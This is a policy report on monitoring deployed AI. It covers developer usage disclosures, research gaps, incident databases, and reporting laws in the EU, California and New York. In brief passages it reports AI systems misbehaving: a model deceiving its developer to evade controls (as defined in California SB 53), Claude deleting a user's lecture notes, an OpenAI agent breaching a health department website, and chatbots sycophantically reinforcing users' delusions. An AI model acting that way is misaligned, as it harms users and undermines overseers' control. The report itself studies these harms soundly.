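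A company can score highly even when it lacks information about how its models are used. Under the 2025 rules, it can earn a point by saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, disclosed that they lack key information from deployers about how much their models are used and for what. These disclosures are useful, but Writer's 100% score does not mean that the public knows what its customers do with its models.

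None of the 13 companies published detailed statistics on how much its flagship model was used, either. An outsider who learns of ten serious errors therefore cannot tell whether they occurred in ten thousand uses or ten billion.

The index can also miss valuable disclosures. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI had published much more than Anthropic about effects on users' mental health, but no indicator covered this. OpenAI's low score for usage data therefore does not reflect its estimates of how many users are in distress, which are among the few figures any developer has published about people who may be in danger.

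### How little published research concerns deployment

Developers also publish research papers, but few of these deal with the settings in which harm is most likely. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

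They then searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with high-risk areas. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they divided the credit for each one among the institutions according to their share of its authors. After this adjustment, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) concerned the high-risk areas, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%).

| Area | Company papers | University papers |
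|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |

None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or relationships between users and chatbots, although OpenAI's staff had seen both at Replika in 2020. Only four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering, which every large chatbot depends on. Strauss and colleagues also found little or no published research on how widely deployers add safeguards to products built on an API, or how well those safeguards work.

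The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those on making models faster or more capable. About 16% of the companies' papers, or roughly 244, were on safety and reliability. Even if all 67 were safety papers, they would be 27% of that research. The true share is probably closer to 13%, judging by how many papers in each area counted as safety work.

The keywords for medicine were also narrow ("hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance"), so the search could easily have missed a paper on whether chatbots give patients good advice. And companies do research they never publish. Still, the counts are so low that a few missed papers would not change the overall result. The universities did only slightly better, which suggests that commercial incentives are not the whole explanation. Academics cannot easily study deployed products, because the companies have the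 data.

### Testing the case for limited monitoring

Developers can notice the large or obvious uses of their models, even though nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. OpenAI knew how people were using Replika, Axon publicly announced Draft One, and FoloToy advertised a teddy bear with GPT-4o in it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that pre-deployment tests can find only the problems somebody thought to look for, but once a model is in use, its developer can also find out what people do with it. Uses are hard to predict, which is a good excuse for not having a test at release but a poor one for still not having it a year later.

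Developers also leave much of the responsibility to deployers, who know their own setting best. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, want deployers to evaluate systems for unfair treatment because they are closer to the people affected. But they also want model suppliers to disclose whom they serve and to study how their design choices affect fairness later on.

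Many deployers do not appear to monitor the AI systems they use. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, did so. It also cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for monitoring after release. These figures cover many kinds of AI, and a firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails may not need a monitoring programme. The figure for health tools is more worrying, because a regulator already oversees them.

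A diligent deployer can also miss a fault because it has too few cases. Suppose 200 companies each use the same model 1,000 times a month, and it makes a particular dangerous error once in 2,000 uses (invented figures). The chance that a given company sees no such error in a month is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{1000}\approx 61\%$$

About 121 of the companies would see no cases, 61 would see one and might take it for a fluke, and only 18 would see two or more. Together they would see about 100. Someone who received all their reports would recognise the fault within the first month, and the developer is usually the only organisation connected to all the companies.

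Privacy is a stronger objection. Errors matter most in medical notes, police interviews and confessions to a chatbot, but people have good reason not to want a technology company to study these. Removing names is not always enough, since Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an AI agent's actions could identify its user.

Privacy does not fully explain why developers publish so little about how their models are used. A developer can publish the number of customers in each sector, or of complaints by type, without revealing anyone's conversation. With a system like Clio, it can also describe the conversations themselves in general terms. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge another reason for secrecy, which is that competitors could learn about a company's customers from usage data. Privacy is a stronger objection to following up individual users to find out what happened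 to them than to publishing such summaries. Follow-up would require consent, as it does in medical research.

Gradual release is meant to make up for what tests miss. Google told the Transparency Index that it may test a model internally first, then release it to trusted outsiders and then to a small share of users, and that it may stagger the release by country and language. It requires further tests and protections before people under 18 get access. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed the stages of their releases.

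A short trial with few users is sensible because it limits how many people are affected by a fault that shows up quickly, but it can easily miss rare or slow harms. Developers also learn only about what they measure, and OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic update mainly measured how much users liked it.

### Proposals for shared monitoring

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings companies together with researchers and civil society groups. Its paper *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya, recommends that developers share information on how people use their models, support research on wider effects such as those on jobs and the environment, report incidents and policy violations, and publish summaries of user feedback.

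Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that developers were doing these things. Developers collected some of the information but generally did not share it, partly because responsibilities had not been agreed, so each organisation could easily blame another. Pratt and Tanjaya therefore want companies, researchers and civil society to agree on common standards. They also suggest legal protection for researchers who study the data, and government rules where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest.

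Stein and colleagues would give governments a larger role. Their main proposal is to connect three kinds of information: where companies have built a model into products, how people use those products, and what harm or benefit results. The FDA does something similar when it combines statistics on a drug's effects in the population with reports from individual doctors. It can then change the warning label or withdraw the drug.

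One proposal is for governments to start by asking for a short list of figures, including use by sector and region, the purposes of requests, how often models use connected tools, and the number of requests declined and accounts closed. Each figure has a drawback. For example, a company that must publish how much misuse it finds has a reason to look less hard for it. Governments could ask companies to provide the data voluntarily at first, then require it by law. Britain's statistics office can already legally require businesses to answer its surveys.

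Strauss and colleagues would go further and open companies' records to outsiders in tiers. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies that took part would receive some protection from lawsuits, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. This protection would help because detailed logs can be used as evidence against the company that keeps them. It might also weaken the position of people like the Raines, so its limits would matter a great deal.

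Some of these ideas have been put into practice, at least in part.

| Proposal | Known examples | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish how people use models | Anthropic's usage reports | Comparable figures from most developers |
| Report misuse and policy violations | Accounts of selected malicious uses | Regular counts across all customers |
| Share user feedback | Forms and email addresses for complaints | Summaries, and what the company did in response |
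| Let outsiders study real use | Anonymised information that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce | A procedure open to any qualified researcher |
| Supply usage figures to governments | Voluntary agreements on testing models before release | A regular supply of data after release |
| Agree on common standards | NIST's list of categories and obstacles | The standards themselves |

Developers may share more in private than the public record shows. Some laws require reports of serious incidents, but they cover only part of what these proposals ask for.

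Linking use to outcomes has progressed least. Finding out whether a new model had made medical notes more dangerous, for example, would require the date of the update from the developer, a sample of drafts and corrections from the scribe company, and the patients' later records from the hospital. Stein and colleagues leave open who should pay for such work. They warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and that independent researchers would need money and access to the data.

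## Incident databases and reporting laws, tested on the cases

Because developers publish little about how people use their models, outsiders learn about failures mostly from the press and court filings. Two public databases collect these accounts. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on human editors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort the news.

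Incident databases define "incident" differently from the laws that require companies to report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the term as of July 2025.

### How an event becomes an entry

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, began the AI Incident Database in 2018 because AI had no equivalent of aviation's accident archives. Anyone can submit a source, and editors decide whether it describes a specific event in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). Articles about the same event are filed as "reports" under one incident number. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173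 AI Incident Reports*), and its numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July. If editors have kept up that summer's pace, the numbering is now at about 1,800.

An event counts as near harm here only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A built-in safeguard that worked as designed does not count. If a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, that is near harm. If a doctor deletes a wrong drug name from an AI scribe's note before signing it, the error probably doesn't qualify, because the doctor's review is part of how the scribe is supposed to work. Errors that people catch are likely to be far more common than those that injure somebody, and would reveal a weakness earlier.

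An event also needs a public source, preferably one that is free to read. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to miss harm inside private organisations.

The editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Between May and July 2026 they added 148 incidents, about 15 of them from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Fake election videos had led them to look more closely at Kosovo's local press and then to search older coverage (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The resulting entries preserve events that the international press had ignored, but they do not show whether Kosovo has more of them than its neighbours. Incidents can also be added late. A California man attempted suicide in March 2025 after GPT-4o allegedly reinforced his delusions,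 and the editors added the case more than a year later.

The OECD's monitor starts from a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. An incident has led to harm, directly or indirectly, while a hazard could plausibly lead to it. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the majority label. Another model writes the event's title and summary from three articles, chosen by their outlets' national rank.

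To avoid duplicates, the software compares each new summary with those already in the monitor and uses a model to check whether any of the ten closest describe the same event. But it collects articles for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. An incident may therefore be counted again when a lawsuit or verdict is reported.

OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards by 12 November 2026. Entries from a few days that month vary enormously. One covers a fraudster who forged a £154 million takeover bid with ChatGPT, and another covers a professor who recovered his lecture notes after Claude deleted them. The hazards include a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. A total that combines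 such different entries has no obvious meaning. Some labels also contradict the entries' summaries. An entry on AI-assisted hacking in Hyderabad mentions "significant financial fraud", but the monitor's model labelled it a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred.

### The Ontario audit as an entry

OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* classifies the Auditor General of Ontario's audit of AI scribes as an incident and lists physical injury among the types of harm. The model's published reasoning is that errors had already occurred "during testing and some actual use" and that these "confirm realized harm or at least harm that has occurred indirectly".

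The auditors, however, examined notes from two simulated conversations and reported no injured patient, so the errors in those notes are a hazard under the OECD's definitions rather than an incident. The privacy breach in the audit might count as an incident because it may have violated a law protecting people's rights, but an unapproved tool caused it.

The AI Incident Database's rules would probably class the test errors as an "issue", the category for dangers that have not yet led to a known harmful event. A researcher counting injuries from medical AI would therefore find one from this audit in the monitor and none in the database. The monitor also has a single entry for all 20 vendors, but it might have had 20 if a newspaper had found the same faulty products one at a time.

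### What Li and colleagues found in 499 incidents

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) manually classified 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. They left out the OECD's monitor because it is automated and defines incidents more broadly. For each incident, they recorded up to two kinds of harm, up to two groups of people harmed, and every contributing failure.

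| Failure that contributed | Incidents, out of 499 |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud with a faked voice | 198 |
| Problems with how developers collected and used data | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 |
| Hallucination | 56 |
| Output that broke the norms of its context | 36 |
| Professional use without a proper check of the output | 23 |
| Failure of safety guardrails | 13 |
| Use the developer had not anticipated | 6 |

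Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image. An earlier study of AI incidents in general found the opposite. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's capabilities mostly deal with harm to its users, whereas protecting everyone else depends on how people use the model.

That conclusion fits their data, but the data depend on what gets reported. Li and colleagues warn that the press may over-report deepfake impersonations, which are sensational and easy to understand. Problems that companies find in their own testing rarely become public, and employees who use AI at work without permission have reason to hide it. Both databases also define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up over months.

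The kinds of failure in this report's cases are therefore probably among the worst covered. The 499 incidents include one coded as addiction, one as over-reliance and five as emotional distress. OpenAI later estimated that 1.2 million people a week showed heightened attachment to ChatGPT, though that figure isn't comparable with a count of incidents. Li and colleagues also collected their data before the Raines sued OpenAI. More recent collections contain more such cases. Of the 148 incidents added in the summer of 2026, 11 concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or personal relationships. But a slow decline in someone's mental health is still recorded as an incident only if it ends in an event that a journalist or a court can describe.

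Physical harm was rare in the study, with nine cases, including five deaths. Some of the recorded harms are not established facts, because the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome when an account did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, the researchers assumed the decision was a mistake.

### Why a count of incidents gives no rate

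Suppose that people use a product *U* times, that a share *r* of the uses ends in harm, and that a share *d* of the harmful cases becomes public. The number of incidents in a database is then

$$N = U \times r \times d$$

A safety comparison needs *r*, but the database contains only *N*. Developers rarely publish *U*, and nobody knows *d*. The figures below are invented.

| | Famous chatbot | Specialist hospital tool |
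|---|---|---|
| Uses, U | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Harm per use, r | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Harmful cases | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share that becomes public, d | 5% | 1% |
| Entries in the database, N | 50 | 5 |

The hospital tool is 50 times as dangerous per use but has a tenth as many entries. A rise in incidents from one year to the next may likewise reflect a worse product, more users or more interest from reporters. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to use incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

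The OECD divides its count of incidents and hazards by the total number of news events about AI, and reports that this share has fallen. But the share would fall if newspapers wrote twice as much about AI investment, even if no product had become safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses such data more suitably, sorting the coverage into 14 themes and tracking which are gaining or losing attention.

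Airlines record how far they fly, so aviation deaths can be compared with the amount of travel, while AI incident tracking lacks a similar measure of use. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths since 1970, adjusted for passenger miles.

### Who has to report, and what counts

Reporting laws could fill some of these gaps because they don't depend on press coverage. The list below gives the main laws as of early December 2026.

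| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authority | On paper, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
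| EU AI Act, most advanced models | The model's developer | Much the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European Commission's AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
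| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Largely follows California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| US medical-device rules | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also malfunctions that could cause either if repeated | 30 days for most manufacturers' reports; 10 working days for hospitals | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), manufacturers | Yes |

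Of the reporting laws, the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems have the least clear starting date. Article 73 of the AI Act contains the reporting duty, and *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But Article 113 also postpones the sections that define which systems are high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, including some in law enforcement, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reporting duty presumably cannot apply to these systems earlier, because the rules that classify them as high-risk will not yet be in force.

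These delays come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft reporting guidance in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but the final guidance had not appeared by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry complaints that the act leaves key terms in the definition vague or undefined.

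The duty has applied to the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) describes the most advanced models as those whose computing capabilities could significantly affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The law presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations belongs to this group. A voluntary code of practice supplies the details, and most large developers have signed it, though Meta refused.

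Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to physical or mental health. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the developer must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to a death is enough to start the process.

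California's threshold is much higher. SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.
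- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The shooting at Tumbler Ridge killed or wounded 35 people, so an attack of that size would fall below the threshold of 50. California exempts the reports from public records requests and will publish an anonymized annual summary from 2027. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the state, an option that the EU's deadlines for companies do not give them.

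### Four events under these definitions

The table shows which cases from the earlier sections these laws would cover if each had happened in December 2026 within the relevant law's jurisdiction.

| Event | AI-specific laws | Other safety laws | Who would have to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI scribe puts a drug the patient never took in a clinical note | No, unless it seriously harms someone and a developer learns of it | Only if the scribe is a medical device | The scribe's manufacturer; a hospital too, if the patient dies or suffers serious injury |
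| An AI-drafted police report contains a false statement | Probably not | None apparent | Probably nobody |
| A toy tells a child where to find matches | No, if nobody is hurt | Possibly US consumer-product law | The toy maker, importer or shop |
| A user ends up in hospital with psychosis after weeks of conversation | Probably in the EU, if the developer suspects a link; not in California | None apparent | The model's developer |

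**The clinical note.** Medical device law suits this case better than the AI laws because it covers malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone. In the United States, a manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, and European device law also covers incidents that might have led to serious harm. But these rules often do not apply to scribe companies. Congress exempted much administrative and record-keeping software from the definition of a device, and according to the news report described earlier, none of the 27 scribes in use in England was regulated as a device.

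If a patient were seriously harmed, the developer of an advanced model inside the scribe might have to report it in the EU, where indirect harm counts. The developer would first have to learn of the harm from the hospital or the scribe company.

An AI tool that drafts police reports may not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because the act's list of high-risk law enforcement uses includes evaluating the reliability of evidence but does not mention drafting reports. A supplier could also argue that drafting is only preparatory work, which the act can exempt. If the tool did count as high-risk and a false statement in a report put someone in jail, the incident might be reportable as a breach of fundamental rights, but not before December 2027. California's law on AI-written police reports does not require anyone to report an error. A defence lawyer is the person most likely to discover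 one, but has a duty to the client, not to future defendants.

American manufacturers, importers and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if they have information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury, even if no one has been hurt. PIRG's test of the toy Kumma arguably would have given FoloToy and its American sellers such information. But it is unclear whether something a toy says counts as a defect under this rule, and no regulator or court appears to have decided. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that software has never faced this kind of scrutiny as a consumer product.

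**The breakdown.** The EU's rules come closest to working as intended in this case, because the code of practice explicitly includes serious harm to mental health and the developer has the conversations. But the duty to report depends on what the developer knows. Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI three times about his month-long delusion and reached only customer support. If the staff who read such messages do not recognise a possible serious incident, the 15-day period may never begin. A developer can also reasonably doubt the cause, as OpenAI does in the Raine case, although reasonable suspicion does not require proof.

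In California, one person's suicide or psychosis counts as a critical safety incident only if it falls under "loss of control", which seems a strained description of a chatbot that agrees too readily. A separate California law on companion chatbots requires operators, from July 2027, to tell the state each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. That number will not show who was harmed, but unlike an incident report, it doesn't depend on anyone establishing a cause.

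### What drug and aviation safety do differently

Drug companies must send the FDA serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, whether or not the drug caused them. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. These reports have the same weakness as AI incident databases, because nobody knows what share of side effects anyone reports. Regulators partly get around it by comparing proportions. Let *a* be the number of reports that link a drug to a particular reaction, *b* the drug's other reports, and *c* and *d* the corresponding numbers for all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is

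$$\text{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

The same calculation could be used for chatbots. In an invented example, if 12 of one chatbot's 60 incidents involved self-harm, compared with 10 of 200 for all the others, the ratio would be 20% divided by 5%, or 4. An investigator would have a reason to look at that chatbot without knowing how many people use it. But the ratio can mislead, because reporters look for similar cases involving the same product after a much-publicised lawsuit, which raises the ratio even if the product hasn't changed. Drug regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, and look for confirmation in medical records.

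US aviation tracks accidents and near misses separately. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, while pilots, mechanics and cabin crew report smaller problems confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which had received over a million reports by the time Turri and Dzombak described it. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. These protections give a pilot who lined up with the wrong runway and noticed in time a reason to report the mistake.

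AI has no equivalent of aviation's confidential reporting system for people like the social worker who deleted an invented reference to suicidal thoughts. The comparison with aviation is limited, because airlines fly a small number of certified aircraft types with licensed crews, and a crash is hard to miss. A false sentence in a medical record may never be noticed, so confidential reports would need to be combined with checks of randomly sampled records.

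In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) draw on other sectors' experience to propose combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. This seems right for the four events, because a different person notices the problem each time. It may be a patient reading a letter, a defence lawyer, a parent or a user who has recovered from a delusion, and none of them works for the developer.

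### Objections to wider reporting

McGregor thinks companies keep incidents private mainly because plaintiffs could use the records against them. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar suits were pending. McGregor suggests that companies should collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability.

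That could make products safer, but it would keep the evidence from the people harmed and from other companies whose products have the same fault. Aviation's compromise is more appealing because it protects the person who reports without hiding the accident. A similar rule for AI could stop courts from treating a promptly filed report as an admission of fault, while still letting them see the underlying conversations and logs.

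Small deployers can reasonably worry about the burden of reporting. A hospital with a faulty AI scribe might have to consider device law, data protection law and the AI Act, each with its own deadline. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* notes that the draft is meant to explain how the AI Act's reporting duty fits with those in other laws. The concern about burden is weaker for the largest developers, since they already run automated systems that look for dangerous conversations.

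Over-reporting could make the system useless. If OpenAI had to report every user with possible signs of psychosis or mania, it would file 560,000 reports a week, based on its 2025 estimate. At half an hour per report, a regulator would need 7,000 full-time staff to read them. The EU's threshold of serious harm avoids most of this, and developers can group similar incidents in one report if they file it by the deadline for the earliest incident. For common, less serious errors, a regulator would learn more from regular counts of errors and uses than from thousands of separate reports.

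Under-reporting also hurts companies. McGregor told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*) that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one.

### What new proposals would add

In June 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced H.R. 9333, which would define terms such as failure, hazard, misuse and adverse event, and create a path towards federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary measures. McGregor expects a difficult fight over thresholds and recommends that governments begin with security incidents, where companies are already used to sharing information. This may be the easiest way to start, but it would initially exclude all four events above, since none is a security incident.

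*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three larger proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see problems that never reach the press. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If McGregor is right about liability, this could make companies more reluctant to record incidents, unless the evaluators can require them to. All three proposals focus on developers and would do less about a hospital or toy maker that fails to pass on what it knows.

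Australia also plans an AI regulator with rules on rapid incident reporting. The OECD's monitor links the plan to a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent breached a health department website.

The White House accord, which Trump and AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor could check whether a company investigates complaints like Brooks's and reports the serious ones where the law requires it. Whether auditors will do so presumably depends on the minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027.
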